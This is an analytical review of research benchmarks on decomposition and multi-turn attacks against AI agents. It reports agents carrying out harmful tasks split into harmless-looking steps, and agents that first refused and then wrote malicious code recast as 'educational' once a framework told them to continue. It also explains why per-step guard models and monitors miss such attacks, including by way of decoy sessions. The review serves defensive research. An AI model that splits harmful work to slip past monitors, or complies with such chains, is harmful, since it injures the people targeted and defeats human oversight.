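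The researchers tested eight models on 483 cases in simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work. GPT-4.1 judged progress towards the goal on a scale from −3 to 3, and only a 3 counted as success. On average, 80.0% of the attacks succeeded on the first live turn and 91.2% by the third. The final success rate was between 91.3% and 95.0% for seven models and 77.8% for Magistral-Small, whose low refusal rate suggests that it often lacked the skill to finish the task.

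An attacker with a stolen account might be able to plant a false history, and some agent frameworks accept earlier messages as input, so the set-up isn't purely artificial.

To measure how much the invented history contributes, Li, He and colleagues replaced it with a single prompt with the same final goal. On 390 cases, the single prompt succeeded 72.8% of the time and the full attack 95.1%. The history helps, but most of these attacks work without it. The full attack also had up to three live turns, while the single prompt had one, and this difference probably accounts for part of the 22-point gap. In the main test, the success rate with GPT-4.1 rose six points between the first and third turns.

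Agents refused the single prompts in only 0.5% of cases. These prompts already looked harmless, so STAC has no equivalent of the openly harmful whole tasks that DecompBench agents refused nine times in ten. STAC shows that agents will take a damaging final step when the request sounds routine, but these figures don't establish whether they would have refused an honest description of the goal.

The attack was also much weaker when the attacker knew less. In the main test, the attacking model could see all the tools, the data and the starting state of the environment. Li, He and colleagues also ran a small test of 32 tasks on working file and browser tools, where the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. Success against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5% (about 11 tasks), still above the 12.5% (4 tasks) for an attacker without a prepared chain.

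### AgentLAB makes the agent take every step

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the STAC method so that the attacker leads a live agent through the chain. It has 644 test cases in 28 environments and covers five kinds of attack, including tool chaining. GPT-5.1 breaks the malicious task into tool calls, and a verifier checks them in the environment. A Qwen model without safety restrictions then writes a prompt for each call. When the agent doesn't cooperate, the attacker rewrites the prompt based on the response. The attacker has up to 20 turns in total.

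AgentLAB also includes "intent hijacking", in which the attacker uses a persona and a cover story to persuade the agent to do the whole malicious task. Comparing the two attacks gives some idea of what chaining adds to persuasion.

| Model | Tool chaining succeeds | Persuasion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 74.0% |
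| Llama 3.1 | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 27.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that safeguards that resist direct persuasion fail when the attacker asks for a series of individually harmless calls. The results fit that explanation, especially for Claude and Gemini. But the persuasion attacker had seven turns while the chaining attacker had 20, and the study found that attacks succeed more often when they are allowed more turns. A test with equal turns on identical tasks would show how much of the difference is due to chaining.

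The researchers give no table of refusals for whole tasks, but they included only malicious tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused to carry out. When the same model ran as an agent, tool chaining succeeded against it in 94.6% of cases. GPT-5.1 also planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded.

Not every chain would meet the strict definition of a workflow-level attack. In one published example, a turn has a harmless description but includes plainly dangerous text for the agent to save, so a filter that read only that turn could catch it. Some of AgentLAB's success may therefore come from agents failing to read the text they handle, which is a simpler weakness than failing to see how several steps combine.

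### MT-AgentRisk mixes splitting with other disguises

MT-AgentRisk is the benchmark in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, the source of DecompBench's splitting techniques. Li, Yu and colleagues collected 365 harmful tasks, mostly from earlier benchmarks, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to spread each over two to seven turns (3.19 on average). The tasks use a file system, a terminal, a browser, a database or the note-taking service Notion.

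Only 30.4% of the 365 sequences split the harmful task. The other 69.6% keep it whole but disguise it. For example, the operator gives a destructive command a harmless nickname and later asks the agent to run the nickname. The overall success rate therefore measures how well multi-turn disguises work in general, rather than splitting specifically.

All six models, run in OpenHands, completed more harmful tasks when each task was split over several turns. GPT-4.1 read each trajectory and labelled the task completed, rejected or failed. The completion rate rose by 16 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, from about 45% to 72%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the smallest, from about 80% to 89%. GPT-5.2 rose from about 37% to 51%, the lowest multi-turn rate that the researchers highlight. Qwen3-Coder rose by 23 points and Seed-1.6 by 10, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 79%.

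For Claude, splitting the harmful task succeeded 69.4% of the time, and hiding it behind a nickname or a file succeeded 73.2% of the time. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the two methods were about equally effective.

The researchers also varied the number of turns for 70 tasks given to Claude. Attack success rose when a model spread the same task over more turns. It also rose, but by less, when they inserted unrelated simple jobs between the original turns. Those jobs don't split the harmful task any further, so session length itself seems to have an effect.

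DecompBench found no consistent relation between success and the number of subtasks. This is compatible with MT-AgentRisk's finding because MT-AgentRisk lengthened the same tasks and kept the conversation, while DecompBench compared different tasks and cleared the conversation. If long conversations make an agent less cautious, a test that clears the conversation wouldn't detect that effect.

When experts split 100 tasks by hand, Claude's success rate rose from 39% on the whole tasks to 93% on the split ones. The rise was larger than on the full benchmark's machine-written sequences, though the tasks weren't the same.

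MT-AgentRisk's multi-turn results for Claude look inconsistent. Attacks succeeded on 88% of a 100-task subset, which the paper describes as a random sample, but on 72% of all 365 tasks. Variation between runs doesn't explain the gap, because three repeat runs also averaged 88%. A random sample of 100 tasks would score that far above the full benchmark less than once in 10,000 draws, so the 72% figure is safer to quote.

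Human reviewers checked about 300 trajectories that the judge, GPT-4.1, had labelled completed, and agreed with 93.5% of the labels. This check can detect false successes but not successful attacks that the judge missed.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

STAC's 91%, AgentLAB's 73% to 96%, MT-AgentRisk's 51% to 89% and DecompBench's 32% to 68% measure different things, so the higher figures for STAC and AgentLAB don't mean their attacks are the strongest.

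| Benchmark | Who performs the early steps | Chances the attacker gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompBench | the agent, with the conversation cleared each time | one pass through the subtasks | every checkpoint passes |
| STAC | the attack software, before the agent joins | up to three turns for the last step | GPT-4.1 gives the top score for progress towards the goal |
| AgentLAB | the agent, in one session | up to 20 turns, with rewritten prompts | GPT-5.1 finds that the agent did the malicious task |
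| MT-AgentRisk | the agent, in one session | one pass of two to seven turns | GPT-4.1 labels the task completed |

If an agent exported and uploaded customer records but left out one required detail, DecompBench would score the task as a failure, while a judge that reads the trajectory might mark it complete. AgentLAB, unlike DecompBench, also lets the attacker try again after a refusal.

Even similar scores from two benchmarks may not be comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 73.3% in AgentLAB and about 72% in MT-AgentRisk, but AgentLAB's attacker could keep rewriting its prompts and MT-AgentRisk's could not. Claude's score on the MT-AgentRisk tasks would probably have been higher if it had faced 20 adaptive turns.

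Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their own agents once on each of MT-AgentRisk's 365 tasks, and the results show how much attack success depends on the tasks. Splitting the tasks raised the success rate from 32.6% to 48.5% for GPT-5-mini, from 31.8% to 44.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 29.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. On DecompBench's split tasks, GPT-5-mini's rate had been 36 points higher than Qwen's. On MT-AgentRisk, Qwen's was two points higher, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini was probably better at the harder DecompBench tasks, and that advantage mattered less on easier ones. A high attack success rate can therefore reflect an agent's capability as much as its willingness to comply.

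The rerun is also a partial replication, in which a second team using different models again found fewer refusals and more completed attacks. Its method isn't wholly separate, since DecompBench borrows its splitting techniques from MT-AgentRisk, just as AgentLAB borrows its chaining from STAC.

STAC's comparison with MT-AgentRisk also calls for caution. Li, He and colleagues report success rates of 95.1% for STAC and 53.2% for the MT-AgentRisk method, but they ran both in environments they had built STAC for, used STAC's judge, and tested 390 cases for STAC and only 124 sequences for MT-AgentRisk. Their judge found 27.4% of the MT-AgentRisk prompts harmful on their face and none of the STAC prompts. That supports their claim that STAC hides its purpose better, but the exact gap in success rates is less informative.

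Papers that use the same benchmark can define success differently. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reuses MT-AgentRisk and counts an attack as successful if the agent's final response isn't a refusal. That rule would count an attack as successful when the agent tries to delete a database and fails, but not when it deletes the database and then refuses the last request.

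The change from whole to split tasks is safer to interpret within a single benchmark, because the agent, tools and judge stay the same. But the change still depends on the starting completion rate. Claude Opus 5 completed none of DecompBench's whole tasks, so its rate could rise by up to 100 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 already completed about 80% of MT-AgentRisk's, so its rate could rise by only about 20.

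### Which models the results cover

STAC, AgentLAB and MT-AgentRisk report results for models from 2025 or earlier. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* reused MT-AgentRisk in October 2026, but on six older open models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The newest models tested in any of the four benchmarks are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, all in DecompBench. The first two came out before September 2026, so the published scores don't show how later models from OpenAI and Anthropic would do.

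The DecompBench results give a slight reason to expect some improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol refused split tasks nearly three times as often as GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 more than twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. But each newer model was run only once, and both still completed more than 40% of the attacks.

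## How much depends on the framework and the workspace?

The benchmarks in the previous section mainly compared models, but an agent's framework and workspace (the files it can read and change) can matter as much. In one benchmark, attacks on the model Kimi-K2 succeeded 24.6% of the time in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow. In another, GPT-4.1 agreed to a third of requests for malicious code when the workspace was empty, and to 97% when it contained an unfinished malicious program.

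### One model in three frameworks

The Kimi-K2 results come from a benchmark of 2,653 harmful tasks that Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) presented in *AgentHazard*. Each task pairs one of ten harms, such as stealing data or destroying files, with one of ten strategies for introducing it. In a typical task, the agent finds a file with blank fields and a program that fails a check. The program passes only if the agent fills in the blanks with something harmful.

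The researchers ran the tasks in three frameworks, Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow. OpenClaw is open source and can use a browser as well as files and a command line, and IFlow organises work into multi-step workflows. Most of the models were open, meaning anyone can download them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the attacker's goal and each trajectory, and used it to judge whether the agent had done harm.

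Six models have overall results in all three frameworks:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

Attacks succeeded most often in IFlow for every model. Feng and colleagues write that attacks also succeeded consistently more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but the success rate was higher in Claude Code for GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2.5 and, by a small margin, Qwen3-VL.

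The framework can also reverse a comparison between two models. In Claude Code, the attack success rate is 54 points lower for Kimi-K2 than for its successor, Kimi-K2.5, but in OpenClaw it is 21 points higher. A company that picked the safer model in one framework and then deployed it in the other would end up with the more vulnerable one.

### A low score can mean that the agent doesn't work

A model that can't use a framework's tools will complete few harmful tasks, but also few useful ones. This probably happened to Qwen3-32B in Claude Code, where attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time under any of the ten strategies, compared with 59.2% overall in OpenClaw and 82.4% in IFlow. Because the model complied so often elsewhere, it more likely failed to produce tool calls that Claude Code accepted than refused nearly every request. The main results exclude Qwen3-32B in Claude Code.

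Kimi-K2's 24.6% in Claude Code could have the same cause. Feng and colleagues report attack success but not refusals, so readers can't tell from their figures whether an agent was cautious or broken. Running harmless tasks of similar difficulty in each framework would help. If Kimi-K2 also failed most of those in Claude Code, its low attack success rate would be weak evidence of safety.

The researchers attribute the differences to system prompts, tool-call handling, and permissions, but they did not vary these one at a time. They also conclude that a model's safety training doesn't reliably carry over to an agent, but they would have needed to test the same models outside an agent to show that.

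Many of these models may have seldom refused openly harmful requests to begin with. One of the ten strategies states the harmful goal openly, and another splits it into routine subtasks. For GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the open requests succeeded 92.8% of the time and the split ones 88.0%. Splitting raised the success rate for Kimi-K2 in Claude Code from 21.6% to 37.0%. Most of the agents in DecompBench, by contrast, refused about nine in ten openly harmful tasks, so splitting had much more room to raise the success rate.

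### Success as the steps accumulate

Feng and colleagues also had Gemini judge Qwen2.5-Coder's trajectories at several points. Gemini first read only what the agent did in response to the first step, then what it did in response to the first two steps, and so on.

| Framework | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4 | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33.5% | 42.9% | 45.0% | 48.3% | 43.0% |
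| OpenClaw | 29.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| IFlow | 23.5% | 55.5% | 67.6% | 72.1% | 64.2% |

In OpenClaw and IFlow, the rate more than doubled between the first step and the third. In Claude Code it rose by only about a third. The researchers say that a single-turn test would miss most of the harm, which is true of OpenClaw and IFlow but not of Claude Code, where the first-step rate is already 78% of the final one.

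The first-step figures also show that many of these tasks don't meet the strict definition of a workflow-level attack. A judge that was given the goal rated between a quarter and a third of the sessions as harmful after only one step. The wording of that step showed little sign of harm, since no guard model flagged more than 5% of first steps from the text alone.

The rates fall towards the end, which is odd. Any harm an agent has done by the third step still counts at the end of the session, so the final rate should be at least as high. Gemini may have changed some verdicts when given the longer records, or the columns may cover different tasks. In the guard-model test, for example, the four-step column included only the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps.

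### How reliable the AgentHazard figures are

The two tables above give different success rates for attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder in Claude Code and IFlow. In Claude Code, the rate is 57.8% in the main results and 43.0% in the step-by-step results. In IFlow, the rates are 74.7% and 64.2%. The rates for OpenClaw match. Separate runs or different sets of tasks could explain the gaps, but Feng and colleagues don't give a reason.

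The main results may not cover all 2,653 tasks. For most models, the percentages in the ten harm categories are consistent with category sizes of 95 to 115 tasks that total exactly 1,000. The text gives 82.9% as the highest attack success rate, but an appendix lists 90.0% for Kimi-K2 in IFlow.

If two figures for the same agent can differ by 15 points, smaller gaps between frameworks deserve little weight, including GLM-4.6's 12-point gap between Claude Code and OpenClaw. The gaps for Kimi-K2.5 (28 points) and Kimi-K2 (46.5 points) are too large to dismiss this way, and they go in opposite directions. Even without GLM-4.6, then, there is evidence that the frameworks don't rank in the same order for every model.

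The selection of tasks also complicates the comparison. Feng and colleagues ran candidate tasks with Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code and OpenClaw and discarded those that were incoherent or didn't run. The remaining tasks therefore suit those two frameworks, and Qwen3-Coder's 73.6% in Claude Code comes from tasks selected using its own runs. IFlow wasn't used in the selection and still has the highest rates, so the selection probably doesn't explain them.

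### Comparisons with newer models

*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller framework effect. The study tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in each of four frameworks, on repositories in which an outsider had hidden malicious code. Changing the model within a framework moved the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the framework around a model moved it by at most 9.1 points. The rate for Opus 4.8 stayed between 27.6% and 29.4% in all four frameworks.

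The difference from AgentHazard may be because newer models can use the tools of any major framework, so fewer attacks fail for technical reasons. The kind of attack may also matter, since hidden code can run whenever the agent starts the program, regardless of the agent's framework.

In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did find that the framework had a large effect with a recent model. They tested attacks that an outsider plants in an agent's memory, tools or saved files, and scored how early the agent stopped each attack on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 in Codex and 39.4 in Claude Code. Attacks on it succeeded 4.0% of the time in Codex and 16.9% in Claude Code. Six models run in Claude Code scored between 22.7 and 58.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety claim only makes sense for a particular pairing of model and framework.

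Most of the evidence for a large framework effect in *HarnessSafe* comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 scored 43.3 in Kimi Code and 44.5 in Hermes Agent, which gives no sign of a large effect. This comparison is only approximate because those frameworks did not support every test case.

The two studies also disagree on which framework is safer. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in Codex than in Claude Code, while Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna did 7.7 points worse in Codex. Both results can be right, since the models and attacks were different, but they make it hard to call either framework safer in general.

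The effect of the model is easier to establish. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), OpenClaw blocked 83% of attacks when it ran Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% when it ran DeepSeek V3.2. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, on cyber-related tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Changing either the model or the framework can also change which attacks work. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes clearly different weaknesses in OpenClaw and KimiClaw, a hosted service built on OpenClaw, when both ran Kimi-K2.5.

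### From an empty folder to an unfinished program

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, kept the framework fixed and varied the workspace. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench, assumes that the operator is the attacker and has three settings:

- **Empty workspace.** The operator asks for a malicious program in words alone (182 prompts).
- **Single file.** The operator supplies one malicious file with a gap in it and asks the agent to complete it (100 workspaces).
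- **Multi-file workspace.** The operator supplies a malicious program spread over several files, with the body of one function missing (180 workspaces).

The agents ran in OpenHands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. Harmful code then went through a syntax check and a trial run in a sandbox. Each column below counts only cases that passed the one before, as a share of all requests:

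| Workspace | Agent complies | Code is harmful | Code has no syntax errors | Code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 56% | 54% | 50% | 28% |
| Single file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Multi-file | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

These are averages over six models from 2024 and 2025. The published averages for the empty workspace differ slightly (61% compliance and 27% running code), apparently because they include a seventh model that is missing from the other two rows.

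Compliance rose most for the models that had complied least in the empty workspace. GPT-4.1 rose from 33% to 98% with a single file and 97% with several, and GPT-o1 rose from 24% to 60% with a single file and 65% with several. Mistral Large complied with 77% of the prompts in the empty workspace, 57% with a single file and 75% with several.

The code from the single-file setting almost never ran, mostly for reasons other than caution. In about half of those sessions, the agent tried at least once to fill the gap in the file, but its editing tool changed nothing. In about 11%, this problem lasted until the session ended. A lone file may also lack other parts it needs to run. With the multi-file programs, which supplied the imports and the starting point, GPT-4.1's rate of producing malicious code that ran rose from 7% to 44%.

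"Runs" here means the program started and finished without an error. It does not mean a virus spread or spyware collected anything, so even the last column is an imperfect measure of working malware.

### Why an unfinished program changes the task

In an empty workspace, the operator has to describe what the program should do, so the request contains the harmful purpose. If the workspace contains an unfinished program, its files establish the purpose and the operator only needs to ask for the missing part. The surrounding code shows what the missing function should receive and return, and the agent can treat the job as finished when the program works. Saha and colleagues suggest that this turns a harmful request into ordinary code completion.

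Kumar and Maple offer a similar explanation for their Copilot results. When a harmful prompt is an input to a larger job, refusing to process it looks like failing to finish the job. The AgentHazard tasks also rely on this, because the agent can make the failing program pass only by doing something harmful.

A simpler explanation may account for much of the effect, however. Some of the prompts for the empty workspace name the attack, while others describe the same aim without the telltale words. GPT-4.1 wrote harmful code for 15% of the explicit prompts and 49% of the implicit ones. The multi-file programs also largely remove the telltale words, so the fairer comparison is with the implicit prompts:

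| Model | Empty workspace, implicit prompts | Multi-file workspace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 91% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-o1 | 65% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 88% |
| Mistral Large | 91% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 45% |

On this comparison, only GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B wrote harmful code more often when they had a program to complete. Saha and colleagues attribute the lower scores for Mistral and Llama to difficulty filling in the gap, which could hide a real increase in willingness. The GPT-o1 figures need particular caution because its overall rate in the empty workspace is 22.6%, but its rates for explicit and implicit prompts average 41.7%. For each of the other five models, the two figures closely match.

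The unfinished program seems to weaken refusals in some models, but the benchmark doesn't isolate how much of the rise in compliance it causes. Researchers could measure this by giving an agent the same neutrally worded request twice, once in an empty folder with the missing function described in the text, and once with the rest of the program in place.

### How a framework can overturn a refusal

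Saha and colleagues also compared each model inside OpenHands with the same model on its own, using the explicit prompts. Attack success was higher in the agent for six of seven models, and the average ratio of agent to standalone success was 1.6. For Llama 3 8B, attack success rose from 35.0% on its own to 72.5% in OpenHands.

The trajectories suggest a cause. In some sessions, the model first refused, which might have ended the conversation in a chat. But because no person was present, OpenHands automatically told the model to continue. The model then made a plan, recast the job as an educational example, and expanded the example into a full program over the following steps.

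A framework that treated a refusal as the end of the session would close this route. Saha and colleagues did not test that change, so it is unknown how much of the increase comes from the automatic message. GPT-4.1 was the exception among the seven models. Attacks succeeded 34.1% of the time against the model on its own, but 15.0% of the time in the agent, where it often asked a clarifying question that nobody was there to answer.

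The researchers also ran the empty-workspace prompts in two other frameworks and found similar overall results. They had to use a different model in the Codex run, so only SWE-Agent and OpenHands, which both ran GPT-4.1, can be compared directly. The overall attack success rate was 31% for SWE-Agent and 32% for OpenHands, but the two differed in which kinds of requests succeeded. SWE-Agent produced harmful code for 29% of the explicit prompts and 33% of the implicit ones, while OpenHands did so for 15% and 49%.

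The framework's system prompt can also affect compliance. Saha and colleagues added an instruction to check the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting. In the multi-file setting, compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four models and hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. Anthropic reported a similar benefit in chat in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through direct access without a system prompt.

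### Harm hidden in technical detail

A request can also hide its purpose when there is no half-finished program to reveal that purpose. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of about 2,200 requests that describe technical operations but omit their harmful purpose. A program generated the requests across many areas of cybersecurity, and several language models checked that each was harmful but did not state its intent.

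The researchers tested nine agents in OpenHands and found that safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity. A good result on one type of attack is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the model and framework stay the same.

Checking the agent's actions step by step caught considerably more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the initial prompt, though it still missed some. Xu and colleagues also tried a "dry run", in which the same model works through its planned actions and their likely consequences before acting. This achieved a meaningful part of the improvement without executing any code. Some of the failures must therefore come from when and how the framework prompts the model to consider consequences, since the model could detect the harm when it looked ahead.

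## Why does checking each step separately fail?

Xu and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions as they happen catches harm that refusals miss. But if honest and malicious sessions contain the same steps and differ only in how those steps combine, a classifier that checks each action separately will flag both equally often, no matter how much it is improved.

### The argument

Suppose that step $a$ makes up a share $H(a)$ of all steps in honest sessions and a share $M(a)$ of all steps in malicious ones. A check reads one step at a time and flags step $a$ with probability $f(a)$. The shares of steps it flags in honest and malicious sessions are then

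$$F_H = \sum_a H(a)\,f(a) \quad \text{and} \quad F_M = \sum_a M(a)\,f(a).$$

If $H(a) = M(a)$ for every step, the two rates are equal whatever $f$ is. A stricter check raises both rates, and a more lenient one lowers both.

Exact equality is a strong assumption, but the argument weakens gradually when it fails:

$$|F_M - F_H| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |M(a) - H(a)|.$$

The right-hand side measures how much the two mixes of steps differ. If it is 0.05, even the best possible classifier can flag steps in malicious sessions at most five percentage points more often than steps in honest ones.

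For example, suppose an agent reads either the customer table or a public manual, and then either saves a copy inside the company or uploads it outside. Honest users run 100 sessions. An attacker also runs 100, half of them harmless decoys:

| Session | Honest users | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Customer table, saved inside | 50 | 0 |
| Public manual, uploaded outside | 50 | 0 |
| Customer table, uploaded outside | 0 | 50 |
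| Public manual, saved inside | 0 | 50 |

In both columns, half of the sessions read the customer table and half upload something outside, so a check on either step alone cannot distinguish the columns. A check on both steps together can catch every theft without stopping any honest work. Without the decoys, every malicious session would read the customer table, compared with half of the honest ones. A check that flagged reads of the table would then catch every theft but also stop half of the honest sessions.

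### A test with matched harmless requests

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about requests to language-model services and test it. They built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse when asked outright, and split each into requests for separate pieces of code that a model will write. They then had language models write 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, and ran the resulting code to confirm that it did the same job.

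One check the researchers tested was Granite Guardian, a guard model that scored each request by itself. It scored a random attack request higher than a random harmless one 49.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

The same guard did better (72%) at distinguishing requests for these pieces from unrelated everyday traffic, and a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences reached 99%. A classifier can therefore detect requests for sensitive pieces of code without being able to identify how the code will be used.

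Every harmless request contained a standard introduction that none of the attack requests had, so the comparison of the two groups leaves it out. The word-based classifier separated the groups almost perfectly (99.99%) with the introduction included, but scored 48.9% without it. An accidental difference in wording like this can make a per-step check look excellent on a benchmark when it has learned nothing about harm.

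The harmless requests began as variants of the attack requests, so the experiment shows what happens when honest users want the same things as an attacker, but not how often they do.

A per-step rule can still stop an attack if it blocks one kind of request for everyone. The attacker needs every piece, so the defender can block the piece that honest users request least. Sun and colleagues calculate that stopping all 91 attacks this way would also block 17.5% of the harmless requests for the same pieces, even if the defender knew exactly what each request provided. Similarly, a company that blocks all uploads to unfamiliar addresses blocks the harmless ones too.

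### When a single step gives the attack away

The better an attacker disguises each step, the more closely a real attack fits the argument. In simulated sessions of split-up requests, Pramod and colleagues found plenty of evidence in single messages. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the attacks while flagging no more than 10% of harmless sessions. A monitor that read the full history caught 96% under the same limit.

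The single messages were informative because many of the steps were harmful by themselves. Claude Opus 5 labelled the sessions and found at least one such step, such as breaking into an account, in 1,059 of the 1,164 attack sessions. A competent per-step check should catch those steps, so these sessions mostly fall outside the strict definition of a workflow-level attack. They may also be more blatant than real attacks, because the model that wrote the agent's side of the conversation had access to the attacker's goal.

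### What guard models flagged

Kothamasu and colleagues showed DecompBench's subtasks to three guard models one at a time, without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0%. A human reviewer labelled 150 of the subtasks and agreed with each guard on at least 94% of them.

The guards therefore flagged about 3% of the steps in these attacks. Kothamasu and colleagues don't report how often the guards flag steps from honest work, so the argument's equal flag rates remain an assumption here. They also don't report results for the undivided tasks. If the guards missed many of those too, the 97% would partly reflect gaps in the guards. As Pramod and colleagues point out, guard models are often tied to a fixed list of harms, and forging an audit log entry may not be on it.

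For AgentHazard, Feng and colleagues varied how much of each attack the guard could read. They gave four guard models the text of the first step, then the first two steps joined together, and so on. The table shows the share of tasks that each guard flagged as unsafe:

| Guard model | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4, longer tasks only | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
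| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 16.2% |

The four-step column covers only the longer tasks, about half of the total, so the drop in the last column doesn't mean that the final steps made the attack harder to detect. If Llama Guard still flagged 35% of the longer tasks when it had all their steps, it must have flagged about 19% of the shorter ones for the overall rate to be 27%.

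Detection rose from 0.9–4.1% when the guards saw the first step to 15–27% when they saw all the steps. The guards stayed the same, so the extra text must account for the rise. This is what the argument predicts, but the later steps may also be more suspicious by themselves. Feng and colleagues could test this by giving the guards each later step alone. If the guards flagged few of those steps but did flag the joined text, the combination would be responsible.

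Even when given every step, the guards missed between 73% and 85% of the tasks. The largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 0.6 billion, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the training data limits performance. The guards read only the instructions, not the agent's actions. The test included no harmless tasks, so it can't rule out that the guards simply flag longer instructions more often.

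### Why nearly every flag would be false

Suppose that a guard flags 3% of steps, that a session has six steps, which is the DecompBench average, and that the flags are independent. The share of sessions with at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.167.$$

Suppose also that the guard flags honest steps at the same rate, and that one session in 10,000 is malicious. That last figure is only an illustration, but Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in practice, unlike in benchmarks. In a million sessions, the guard would produce these results:

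| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 17 |
| Honest | 999,900 | about 167,000 |

A reviewer who opened every flagged session would find one attack in about 10,000, the same as when picking sessions at random. The reviewer would never see the other 83 attacks.

Bayes' rule shows why. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are malicious, $t$ the share of malicious sessions the check flags, and $f$ the share of honest sessions it flags, then

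$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

When $t = f$, this equals $\pi$, so the flag adds no information.

The independence assumption affects how many sessions the guard flags, but not how useful each flag is. If the flags all fell in the same few sessions, the share of sessions flagged could be as low as 3%. If flags are independent, the share rises with session length, and at 3% per step, a session with 100 tool calls has a 95% chance of at least one flag.

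When attacks are rare, even a check that can tell attack sessions from honest ones can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 in a million sessions are attacks, a check that caught them all could flag only about one honest session in 10,000 for half of its flags to be correct. With six steps per session, that is about one honest step in 60,000. Pramod and colleagues' monitors have a much looser limit of 10% on false flags. In those million sessions, the single-message monitor would catch 78 attacks and the full-history monitor 96, but each could flag up to 100,000 honest sessions.

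### Missing history and ignored history

An agent can have the same limitation as a per-step check. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation between DecompBench subtasks, so the agent had to decide whether to refuse based only on the current request and whatever the workspace revealed.

In Kumar and Maple's Copilot study, the agent answered the harmful questions in all 816 cases, even though it had the history of earlier steps. The questions were in plain words, so it didn't have to infer a hidden goal. The limits of checking each step separately therefore can't explain why it complied.

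More context should help when a check fails because it can't see earlier steps. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) partly supports this, finding that a monitor that considered many separate requests together reduced misuse, though attacks split across requests still often got through. In the Copilot study, however, the earlier turns seem to have made the backends less cautious.

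DecompBench cleared the conversation, and its agents refused 2% to 17% of split tasks. Rerunning it with the conversation kept would show how much of that result comes from missing history. If the agents refused far more tasks, missing history would be the main cause. If they refused about as few, the agents would be failing to use the history even when they had it. The second result is quite possible, because AgentLAB and MT-AgentRisk kept the conversation and their attacks still succeeded often.

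### Why an agent might comply with the history in view

Developers may train models to refuse mainly on examples of single harmful requests, which would make the training less effective in the middle of a long job. The Copilot results fit this explanation, since the backends refused when the request came in one step. But Kumar and Maple had no access to the training data, and the other explanations predict the same refusals.

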